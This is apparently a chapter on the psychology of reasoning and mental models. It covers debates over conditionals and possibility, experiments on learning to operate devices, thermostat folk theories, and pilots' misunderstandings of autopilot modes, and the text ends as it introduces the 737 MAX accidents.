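These numbers are consistent with each other, yet the premise has a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion has a probability of 0, so the inference is not probabilistically valid. This fits the way people talk, since they can believe that the car starts when they turn the key and still not expect it to start without fuel.

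### The chain smoker

The original model theory had trouble with "if" for a related reason. It gave "if A then B" three fully explicit models: A with B, B without A, and neither. The sentence was true if any of them held, and these are the same cases in which the material conditional is true. The theory therefore made it valid to infer "if you become a chain smoker, your health will improve" from "you will not become a chain smoker". If the premise is true, one of the two models without A must hold, so the conclusion is true on this account.

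The probability conditional avoids this. Someone might give a probability of 0.99 to the premise that they will never become a chain smoker, but only 0.01 to the conclusion that if they do, their health will be better.

Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015), in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*, solved the problem differently, by treating sentences with "or" and "if" as claims about what is possible. "Pat visited England or she visited Italy, or both" is true provided that it is possible that she visited only England, possible that she visited only Italy, and possible that she visited both. Similarly, "if A then B" requires all three of its models to be possible and A without B to be impossible. The fact that you will not become a chain smoker does not establish that you could become one and be healthier for it, so the strange conclusion no longer follows. They presented this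 as the proper reading of a theory that others had misunderstood, but Oaksford and his co-authors called it a radical revision.

People assume the possibilities by default, until they learn otherwise. Someone who hears that Miguel is at the beach or at home doesn't consider that he might be in both places. Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018) specify that the theory is about *epistemic* possibility, which covers whatever is consistent with a person's knowledge. It is not possible in this sense that the moon is made of cheese, although the idea does not contradict itself.

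The revision also ruled out the inference "A, therefore A or B, or both", which logic and probability both allow. In the revised theory, the conclusion does not follow because A gives no reason to think that B is possible. Orenes and Johnson-Laird had already found that Spanish participants tended to reject the inference from "Ana read *Don Quixote*" to "Ana read *Don Quixote* or a newspaper, or both", but tended to accept it when "a novel" replaced "a newspaper". They knew that *Don Quixote* is a novel, so the premise supported both parts of the conclusion.

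### Testing inferences about what is possible

In 2016, Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird tested the revised theory against probabilistic validity. Participants read sentences that used "or" to join predictions such as "a nuclear weapon will be used in a terrorist attack in the next decade". They judged whether various conclusions followed and estimated probabilities. The most important inference was from "A or B, or both" to "possibly A and B". No standard logic of possibility allows this inference, although it seems obvious. If A is impossible and B is true, the premise is true but the conclusion is false.

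Most participants accepted this inference. They also accepted "possibly A" and "possibly B", and rejected only the possibility that neither would happen. Their probability estimates for the four combinations (both events, only the first, only the second, neither) added up to well over 100%, which is inconsistent. The experimenters concluded that the results supported the model theory, and that people's probability estimates did not determine which inferences they accepted. But in the third experiment, which covered twelve further inferences, participants accepted the probabilistically valid ones more often. Oaksford and his co-authors attributed this mainly to simple inferences from "A and B" that did not mention possibility.

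The table compares the standards on four inferences. The evidence for the third comes from a later study by Ragni and Johnson-Laird in which the sentences began with "possibly".

| Inference | Standard logic | Probabilistic validity | Revised model theory | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not A; so if A then B | valid | not valid | does not follow | reject it |
| A; so A or B, or both | valid | valid | does not follow | reject it |
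| A or B, but not both; so A or B, or both | valid | valid | does not follow | reject it |
| A or B, or both; so possibly A and B | not valid | disputed | follows | accept it |

### Objections and replies

Oaksford and colleagues objected that the experiments tested "possibly", while their theory is mainly about "if". Nobody had worked out what probability a statement about possibility should have. If "possibly A and B" means only that A and B do not contradict each other, then its probability is 1 for any compatible pair of events, and every inference to it is probabilistically valid. Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2019) replied in *How to infer possibilities* that the results refute the probability theory insofar as it applies to possibilities. If the theory makes no prediction about "possibly", however, the experiments show only that it is incomplete, and they are not evidence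 against its account of "if".

A more damaging objection was that the revision led to absurd results. Suppose you are told that Mary is in the library or working on her computer, or both. The library's website then shows that it is closed today, so she cannot be there. Anyone would conclude that she is working on her computer. But if the first sentence asserts that Mary may be in the library, it contradicts the website, and no sensible conclusion follows.

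Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, answer this kind of case. Each possibility holds by default, unless we know otherwise, and the "or" sentence is true as long as at least one of them holds. The website rules out the models with Mary in the library and leaves the one with her at the computer. This works, but the claim is weaker than the 2015 version, in which the sentence was true only if all three cases were possible.

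Oaksford and his co-authors found another absurdity in the second row of the table. If "A or B" does not follow from A, then A should be consistent with the denial of "A or B". But that denial means "neither A nor B", which contradicts A. Johnson-Laird and Ragni avoid the contradiction by distinguishing logical validity from necessity, and they hold that people judge inferences by necessity. They accept that the inference is valid but say it is not *necessary*, because a necessary conclusion refers only to facts or possibilities that the premises refer to, and denies none of them.

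The critics also wanted a proof that the revised theory was consistent, like the proofs logicians have for standard systems. Without one, they argued, nobody could tell whether the new inferences were correct or illusions like the one about the ace in the hand of cards. Hinterecker and colleagues replied that the theory did have a standard of correctness, but that the demand for a complete formal system was "chimerical for everyday reasoning". Johnson-Laird and Ragni add that psychologists need a theory clear enough to test and to run as a computer program. A working program shows that the theory is definite, but not that it is consistent.

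Some of the results might also be due to odd wording. Oaksford and his co-authors searched a collection of 100 million words of British English and found "or" 355,615 times. It appeared with "or both" 819 times and with "but not both" 26 times, mostly in technical or legal documents. A premise that ends in "or both" practically states that both are possible, so participants may have just been agreeing with its wording. Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024), in *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, reply that a mismatch between "or both" and "but not both" cannot explain why people reject the inference in the third row. The inference in the opposite direction has the same mismatch, yet people were more willing to make it. Their reply does not address the suggestion that "or both" gives away the answer in the fourth row.

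Other experiments used a plain "or". People tend to accept that if Eric drinks red or white wine at lunch, then he drinks red wine at lunch. They reject the inference that if Eric drank red or white wine at lunch today, then he drank red wine at lunch today. Johnson-Laird and Ragni explain that a habit can include both wines, so people merge the two possibilities into one.

The critics explained the 2016 results by proposing that people call something possible when nothing they know rules it out. Someone who has heard only that Mary is in the library or at her computer cannot rule out either, and so says that both are possible. On this view, the possibility is not part of what "or" means. Now that the model theory lets people withdraw possibilities, the two explanations make much the same predictions about these inferences. But Oaksford and his co-authors concede the drawback that if model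 theorists adopted this explanation and returned to their original meanings, the chain-smoker inference would be valid again.

### Common ground, and what could separate the theories

Both sides accept that people reject the chain-smoker inference, draw on what they know, and often make inconsistent probability judgments. Johnson-Laird and his co-authors consider this inconsistency a fundamental problem for the new paradigm, because people who have not learned the probability calculus cannot apply it. Oaksford and his co-authors reply that probability theory describes what people should infer, not the mental steps they take, and say they never expected people to follow it exactly.

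The two sides have also moved closer on "if". In 2015, Johnson-Laird and colleagues reported mixed evidence that the probability of "if A then B" equals the probability of B given A. By 2024 the model theorists accepted that the two are equal and derived this from their own theory. In their account, cases without A are possible whether "if A then B" is true or false, so they don't affect its probability, which is the share of cases with A that also have B.

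They also agree that new information can make people give up a valid inference. People who read that a woman will go to a play if she meets her friend, and that she met her friend, infer that she went. Many no longer infer this when they also read that she will go if she has enough money. Byrne, in *Inference and Imagination* (2026), cites such findings as evidence that people reason by imagining possibilities. But the need for money could also lower the probability that she went, much as the empty tank does for the car, so the result doesn't help us choose between the theories.

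Sentences about what might have been could be more useful for testing these theories. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, discusses "If Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped". People who learn that the machine did not stop are much more likely to infer that Abi did not press the button if they were given this sentence than if they were given "If Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". Byrne proposes that the first sentence makes people think at once of both the imagined event and the actual facts. Eye-tracking supports this. People who heard that if there had been roses in a shop there would have been lilies looked back and forth between a picture of both flowers and the same picture crossed out. Byrne argues that this pattern of inference is harder to explain if people calculate conditional probabilities, but she does not test a specific prediction from a probability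 theory.

The revised account of "if" has had mixed support. When adults are asked what is possible under a rule such as "if you wear a white shirt then you wear green trousers", they tend to list all three possibilities it allows, as the theory predicts. But *Modal inferences from conditionals* (2022) found that "if A then B" is true only if A with B is possible and A without B is impossible, and that the cases without A need not be possible. This counts against the 2015 version of the theory, though less clearly against a version in which possibilities hold only by default.

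Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025), in *Reasoning beyond clicks*, let people answer in their own words, because rating scales may push people to answer in terms of probability. They gave 20 people rules, such as "if someone calls, the phone rings", and asked whether the phone rings when someone calls. Another 37 people answered without seeing the rule. In both groups, about 30% of answers were certain, 42% to 46% gave a counterexample, such as that the phone could be on silent, and 24% to 29% used only words like "probably". They take this as support for the model theory. But people gave certain answers about three times as often when the rule was highly probable, and someone who mentions silent mode may be justifying an estimate of probability.

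Oaksford and his co-authors suggest repeating the 2016 experiments with a plain "or" and without "possibly" in the conclusions. If people accept "A and B" as readily as "possibly A and B", their answers are poor evidence that they are reasoning about possibilities. Johnson-Laird and Ragni propose that the rival camps design experiments together, and say that their own theory would be in doubt if people accepted an inference that was valid but not necessary.

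There may already be such an inference. Oaksford and his co-authors cite a study in which people inferred "A or B" from "A and B" more than half the time, although the conclusion adds possibilities that are not in the premise. They also inferred "A and B" from "A or B" more than half the time, which is a mistake by any of the standards, so they may have been agreeing too easily. A task strict enough that people reject the mistaken inference would show whether they still accept the valid one.

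## How people understand simple devices, from the 1980s

Someone at an unfamiliar control panel has to discover most of what they need to know, unlike a participant in a reasoning experiment, who reads all the necessary premises. Knowing how the machine works inside might help. One intuition in the early 1980s was that people who understand a machine will learn to use it faster and remember how for longer. The opposing intuition, that users don't need this knowledge, came from machines such as the telephone. Almost anyone can dial an overseas number after a little instruction, though few people know how a telephone network works. Some major manufacturers of word processors apparently left the inner workings out of their manuals.

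Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, proposed that knowing how a device works helps people operate it only if they can use that knowledge to infer what to do with the controls. In the terms used earlier, a structural model is useful when it supplies knowledge missing from the functional model.

### A control panel with and without a diagram

The two psychologists built a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. A computer controlled the lights, and the aim was to make one of them flash. Twenty people, the rote group, learned only which controls to operate and in what order. Another 20, the model group, first read that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of its inner connections. In simplified form, it showed this:

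```
                        +--> main accumulator* ------+
ship's    --> energy ---|                            |--> phasers*
power*        booster*  +--> secondary accumulator --+

* has an indicator light
```

The power switch lets power into the booster, which feeds both accumulators. The selector determines which accumulator can discharge into the phasers, and each accumulator has its own firing button. An indicator light comes on only if its component is working and receiving power. The explanation did not cover how a booster or an accumulator works.

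The model group had to pass a quiz on this material before going on. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and practised each one until they got it right three times in a row. They took two memory tests that day and a third about a week later.

| | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
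| Correct responses, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Use of shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

The groups differed most on shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. For example, if the booster is broken, its light stays off when the power comes on, and nothing will make the phasers fire. Kieras and Bovair still taught people to set the selector and press a firing button before reporting the fault. Someone who knows what the light means can skip those steps. When asked for shortcuts in the second test, the model group stayed at about 80% correct, while the rote group fell from 70% to 60%.

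However, the model group spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the explanation and saved only about 760 seconds in the training that followed, so they took about six minutes longer overall. The explanation was worthwhile only if their better memory and their shortcuts justified the extra time.

The model group's advantage in learning time was statistically reliable for only three of the ten procedures. One was the first procedure. In the other two, one accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other, an obvious step for anyone who knows the device has two. The rote group took more than twice as long to learn these.

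Almost everyone had trouble with one malfunction, in which the phasers themselves are broken. The main accumulator's light is on, but pressing its button does nothing. The light shows that power has reached the accumulator, so the fault must lie beyond it and trying the other accumulator won't help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. After a week, only 21% of the rote group's responses to this fault were correct, and 11% of the model group's. People seem to have reduced the malfunction procedures to a simple rule of always trying the other accumulator.

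The model group was also more likely to give up without pressing a firing button because they mistakenly believed the device could not work. This accounted for 28% of their errors and 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model can make some parts of performance worse. They also argued that greater motivation alone could not explain the model group's results, since it would not explain why the group made more errors of a particular kind.

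### Working out the procedures

If the diagram helps people by letting them infer procedures, it should help even more when nobody teaches them the procedures. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten students to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. Five of the students had learned the model and could see the diagram throughout.

All five students in the model group began with the main accumulator, and took an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that needs at least seven. Four of the five in the rote group found the procedure for the secondary accumulator first. It needs five actions, and they took an average of 26 to find it. When the panel began to malfunction, the rote group averaged 23.1 actions per fault on the first run through the faults, compared with 9.2 for the model group. By the third run, the rote group was down to 8.2 and had procedures as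 good as the model group's, so the main benefit of the diagram was that the model group had less searching to do.

Judging by their comments, students without the diagram worked from left to right or tried every combination. More than half of their button presses on the first run could not have worked, for example because the power was off. One student with the diagram also pressed a firing button before turning on the power, but did it to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. All five members of the rote group said at some point that the device was unreliable or random, although it behaved the same way for everyone, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. These comments are only suggestive, because each group had just five students.

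### Which part of the explanation helped

The model group had learned an entertaining story, the reasons for some of the components, and a map of the connections. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports a third experiment, with 30 students, that separated these. Some students learned the connections without the story, from a version that called the phasers a "pulser" and the accumulators "activators". Others read the story, which covered antimatter, dilithium crystals and the physics of energy storage, but were not given the connections, and their diagram left out the controls. All the students then tried to work out what to do in ten situations.

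| Average number of actions per situation | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Students who had the connections got all their benefit from them and none from the story. Among students without the connections, those who read the story did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Each of these two groups had only five students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

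Kieras also wrote a computer program to show that the connections are enough to produce the procedures. It contained about 50 general rules and the diagram, written as a list of statements. The program looked for a path that would carry power from the source to the phasers, listed the control settings that would open the path, and applied them. If the phasers did not fire, it used the indicator lights to work out which component had failed and looked for another path. When students performed the same actions as the program, they tended to pause where it had to make more inferences. The program is close to what Craik had in mind, because it predicts the state of the machine by following the same connections as the power.

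Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, drew two conditions from this work. Knowledge of how a device works helps only if it is specific enough for the user to infer the exact procedures, and it is worth teaching only if the user needs to infer them or benefits from doing so. A telephone fails the second condition because the procedure for using it is so easy to memorise. Many word-processor commands fail the first because programmers chose the keys arbitrarily, so a user can't infer which keys close the program from knowing how computers work. The same reasoning would explain the complaint that courses in basic electronics did little to help military technicians find faults in complex equipment. To find a faulty module, a technician needs to know what connects to what in that particular machine, which can't be inferred from Ohm's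 law.

These conditions come from one small panel, on which power either reaches a component or does not. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* later reported that people who learned a model of the panel did no better than those who learned by rote, but Kieras and Bovair's own figures show that they did better.

### Routine problems and new ones

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran used a calculator to test whether people need a structural model of a device only when they have to infer a procedure. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, they taught one group of students the steps for standard calculations, and gave another group instructions that also explained the calculator's internal registers and stack. The two groups performed identically on standard problems, but the group that had learned the model did better on new ones.

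Some calculators store numbers in a stack, a column in which each new entry pushes the earlier ones along. To divide 6 by the sum of 3 and 5, the user enters 6, 3 and 5 and presses the plus key, which replaces the last two numbers with 8. Pressing the divide key then gives 0.75. But if the 8 is already there from an earlier sum, and the user enters 6 and presses divide, the calculator divides 8 by 6. A user who knows about the stack can see what went wrong and will swap the two numbers first, while one who has only memorised the sequence has no way to tell.

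Research on computer software gave less consistent results. Schlager and Ogden taught students to search a database, giving them either a model of the system or a set of methods. Each sped up learning for the queries it fitted, but students had trouble with queries that fitted neither. Richard Mayer gave students a diagram that compared a computer's input to a ticket window and its storage to a file cabinet. They did better at programming than students who had not seen it. But Kieras complained that attempts to show such a benefit with text editors had almost all failed, probably because the explanations were too general for anyone to infer the commands from them.

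### A wrong theory that works

The thermostat is harder to reconcile with the idea that accuracy helps, because many people who use one every day have the wrong structural model. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used the valve theory, but suspected that most people combine it with the switch model (Kempton's "feedback theory"). In the survey of college students, between 24% and 46% said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first.

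Suppose a house is at 15°C and warms by 2°C an hour. It reaches 20°C after two and a half hours whether the dial is set to 20 or 30. The furnace then stops if the setting is 20 but keeps running if it is 30. If the owner sets the dial to 30 and forgets it for four hours, the house will be at 23°C. It would reach 30°C after seven and a half hours.

Kempton still thought that people who turn the dial up too far may get something they want. When the air reaches 20°C, the walls and furniture are still cold, and a person loses heat to them by radiation. Warmer air also heats cold clothes and skin more quickly. Someone coming in from outside may therefore feel comfortable sooner if they let the air go a few degrees above 20°C before turning the dial back. The switch model gives no reason to do this. Kempton did not calculate the size of either effect, so he showed only that the habit could be sensible.

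Kempton was also wary of correcting people. By a rough calculation, American households were saving $5 billion a year by using their thermostats differently than before the 1973 oil embargo. Converting people to the switch model could reduce these savings if they came to believe, like the husband in Kempton's interviews, that turning the heat down at night saves nothing. But they could correct that mistake by adding to the switch model, whereas they would have to replace the valve theory. That may be hard, since three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk their spouse out of turning up the dial.

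Later, in a thesis at the University of Southampton, Revell used case studies to look for Kempton's two theories in other homes, along with two more, in which people treat a heating control as a timer or as an on-off switch. Revell and Neville Stanton reported in 2014 that some householders' accounts of the thermostat clearly fitted the switch theory, but that it was hard to tell whether others fitted the valve theory. The timer and switch theories fitted other controls in the heating system better. British homes often have several such controls, so a person's model of the thermostat alone may not predict what they do.

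*Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined behaviour instead. Smart radiator valves in 47 flats in the south of England recorded residents' temperature settings for 12 months. In 24.5% of households, residents rarely or never touched the controls. The records cover more homes than the 26 New Jersey houses Kempton used, but it is also hard to tell from them how residents think the controls work. A resident who leaves the dial alone may understand that the valve regulates itself, or may just be warm enough. In any case, an inaccurate model would have little chance to do harm where residents rarely use the controls.

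### Thinking one understands

Bill, who gave Kempton the fullest version of the valve theory, called himself ignorant about thermostats, but people more often overestimate how well they understand devices. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a test question, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* and studied it in 12 experiments, the first with 16 graduate students at Yale.

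People overrated their knowledge of facts, the plots of films, and procedures such as how to bake biscuits much less than their knowledge of how devices work. So people seem to judge their functional models fairly well and their structural models badly. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that one reason is that people can often work out how a device operates by looking at its parts, and they mistake this for knowledge they carry in their heads.

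Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop in 2013 when they asked Americans to explain how political policies would work. They also reported that people's views became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021 with three samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their views did not become more moderate.

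People can misunderstand even the devices they use often. In 2006, Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge of bicycles and found that many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Experienced cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some.

People can ride a bicycle without knowing where the chain goes, but overconfidence does more harm when it leads them to skip instructions. In one of the studies that Kieras summarised, people operated electronic equipment with instructions that let them choose how much detail to read. With a radio, they took less than half as long as people who had to read every step, but with unfamiliar devices they could be 39% to 71% slower, because they tried to manage with too little help. Many of the electronics experts read only the statement of the task before trying to use a physiological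 stimulator, a laboratory device that was new to them. They plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and then spent a long time trying to make it work.

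## Pilots and automatic flight, from the 1980s to the 737 MAX

By the early 1980s, engineers were automating power stations, chemical plants and airliners, where a misunderstanding could kill people, not just waste some fuel as it might with a thermostat. Some designers regarded human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and expected a system to work better the less it depended on them.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating part of a person's job could make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge thought that automation left people badly prepared to take over.

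A skilled operator can bring a plant's output to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. But skills fade without practice, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a beginner again by the time it fails. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge doubted that people could learn it in a classroom without putting it to use. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for that. So automation can weaken both kinds of mental model that Gentner distinguished: lasting knowledge of a system and a temporary picture of its current state.

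Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also cannot check the machine's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which people seldom need to take over, may require the most spending on training.

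This argument drew on scattered studies, mostly of industrial plants, and did not establish how well people understood the particular automatic systems they were in charge of. Airline pilots were a good group to ask because they were highly trained and used their systems every working day.

### Modes that change by themselves

A *mode* is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Pressing the accelerator in a car, for example, moves the car forwards or backwards depending on the gear. A driver chooses when to go into reverse, but an airliner's automatic system can change mode without a command from the pilot.

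The Boeing 737-300 had a *flight management system*, which pilots could instruct in two main ways. They could type a whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keypad and have the aircraft follow it. Or they could dial in a single target, such as an altitude, on a separate panel and choose a mode to reach it. The system offered at least five ways of changing altitude.

Some of its mode changes occurred when the aircraft reached a target, such as when it leveled off at a chosen altitude. Others protected the aircraft from unsafe speeds. If a pilot asked for too steep a climb and the airspeed left the safe range, the system switched from the mode that held the rate of climb to one that held the speed. The rate of climb could then change dramatically even though nobody had touched the controls.

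An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. In one case, air traffic controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where they should have begun to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

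### What airline pilots did not know

Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods built on his work in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole.

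The pilots' descriptions were more useful than their ratings. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 25 came from pilots who could not picture how the computer had worked out a descent, and so could not always anticipate what it would do. Wiener had summed up pilots' questions about their automation as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These questions are close to Rouse and Morris's definition of a mental model as something people use to describe, explain and predict a system.

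Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews quickly learned recipes for standard tasks, but their later mistakes and questions showed that they did not fully understand how the parts of the system worked together. They also could not always apply what they knew when they needed it. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle did during take-off but be unable to use that knowledge when a take-off went wrong.

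To examine the gaps more closely, Sarter and Woods built a simulated 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around difficulties from the survey and the training sessions. Of the 20 pilots who flew it, 14 had flown the aircraft in airline service and six had nearly finished their training. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controllers, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

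Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on unusual situations and on predicting what the system would do:

| Task or question | Pilots who answered correctly (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Name the two main mode displays to expect during take-off | 5 |
| Give the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
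| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in each of two kinds of programmed descent | 9 for one kind, 8 for the other |

The first of these could be dangerous. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described what they would do. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two others thought they might hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who gave the right answer, one did not know why the step was needed.

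Seven pilots knew no way of leaving the approach mode, and another seven knew some methods that work but also listed some that do not. Six thought they could leave the mode by pressing the approach button a second time, which has no effect. If controllers told a pilot to turn away from another aircraft, the pilot might not have time to try one method after another.

Experience helped less than one might expect, as the airline pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. In one of these, nine of the 14 airline pilots but none of the six trainees could say what happens if a pilot asks for too steep a climb. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots get by with a few methods they know well and seldom meet a situation that exposes what they don't know.

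Most of the gaps were in the pilots' functional models. They did not know what the system would do in certain situations, which matters more to a pilot than how its computers work. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* similarly states that pilots can do without the engineering details but need to know where the system gets its information, what it controls and what its current targets are.

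However, better knowledge would not have solved every problem. When the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed in the simulator, two indications vanished from the display directly in front of the pilots, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. A pilot can understand a system well and still not notice that something has disappeared from the display. Sarter and Woods also thought that poor displays kept pilots from correcting their mental models, because the pilots could not see what the system had done.

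The simulator study shows that an expert can use a system regularly and successfully and still have serious gaps in their mental model of it. It does not show how often such gaps cause trouble on real flights, because it had only 20 volunteers, the scenario was designed to expose weaknesses, and for some tasks the volunteers described what they would do instead of doing it.

### An autopilot and a pilot as two small machines

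Interviews and simulators can test only a few situations. A computer can try every sequence of events if someone describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model precisely enough. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) demonstrated this with a case recorded by the NASA researcher Everett Palmer.

Palmer's case came from a study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew was at 2,100 feet when controllers cleared it to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which *armed* the altitude capture, meaning that the autopilot would level off there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot automatically entered a "capture" mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and the arming, no longer needed, switched off. A tenth of a second later, the captain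 turned a wheel to change the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of capture mode and back into a climb, but the altitude capture was no longer armed, so the autopilot would not level off at 5,000 feet. The captain noticed as they passed the target and said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed. A pilot who believed that explanation might check the arming more carefully next time and still make the same mistake.

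Rushby described the autopilot and a plausible mental model of it as *state machines*. A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In simplified form, the two machines look like this:

```
AUTOPILOT

climbing,  --near target-->  capturing,  --at target-->  holding
armed                        not armed                   altitude
                                 |
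                                 | pilot selects
                                 | a climb mode
                                 v
                             climbing, not armed
                             (no limit)

PILOT'S MODEL

climbing,  ----------------at target------------------>  holding
limit set                                                altitude
```

In the pilot's model, the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the arming determines where it stops, so changing the climb mode leaves the limit in place. Because this is true for most of the climb, a pilot could use the model for a long time without finding anything wrong with it.

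The two machines agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is set to do so:

pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is in capture mode)

Rushby gave the descriptions and this condition to Murφ, a program that explores combinations of states. It began with nothing armed and applied the possible events in different orders. The events were the pilot selecting one of three modes, the pilot pressing the arming button, the aircraft nearing its target and the aircraft reaching it. After each event the program checked the condition. In 0.24 seconds it found a sequence that broke it:

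| Event | Autopilot's mode | Armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms the capture | climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | capture | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | climb | no | no | yes |

The third row shows why the fault is hard to see. The autopilot has changed in two ways, but the pilot's prediction is still right. The prediction becomes wrong only with the next action, and the display doesn't change then to show that the capture is no longer armed, because that indication had already gone blank.

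Palmer and the computer scientist Nancy Leveson had found the same problem by examining a description of the autopilot by hand, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change and ran the search again, the program found a second disagreement. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude partway through the climb, the autopilot disarmed the capture, but in the pilot's model it stayed armed. Rushby corrected this, and the program found a third disagreement. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during the capture would expect to cancel it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After Rushby made the button do nothing during a capture, only seven combinations of states were reachable, and the two machines matched in all of them.

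The method depends on a guess about what pilots believe. Rouse and Morris had criticised researchers who assume a mental model and then claim that people have it, but Rushby made no such claim. Rushby wanted to find designs that would mislead someone with a reasonable model, which an analyst could take from training manuals. Such a design may be worth changing even if only some pilots think that way. If the analysis finds no problems, however, that shows only that the design agrees with that one model. The method also leaves out attention, stress and difficulty in remembering, apart from one simple test in which Rushby let the pilot forget whether the capture was armed. A light showing whether it was armed solved this problem, provided that the pilot looked at it before every action, but in Palmer's case the captain had a tenth of a second to do so.

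Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who also compared machines with users' models, worked out what a simplified model needs to be adequate for a particular task. It can leave out a great deal about the machine as long as it meets three conditions:

- The user never believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
- The user's actions never cause mode changes that are missing from the model.
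- The model never includes a mode change that the machine will not make.

The captain's model failed the first two conditions, because the captain believed the capture was still set after turning the wheel had cancelled it. The pilots who expected to leave the approach mode by pressing its button again had a model that failed the third condition. By this standard, an accurate model does not have to be detailed, but it must be right about everything that affects the user's task.

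### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX 8, crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which the Lion Air pilots did not know existed.

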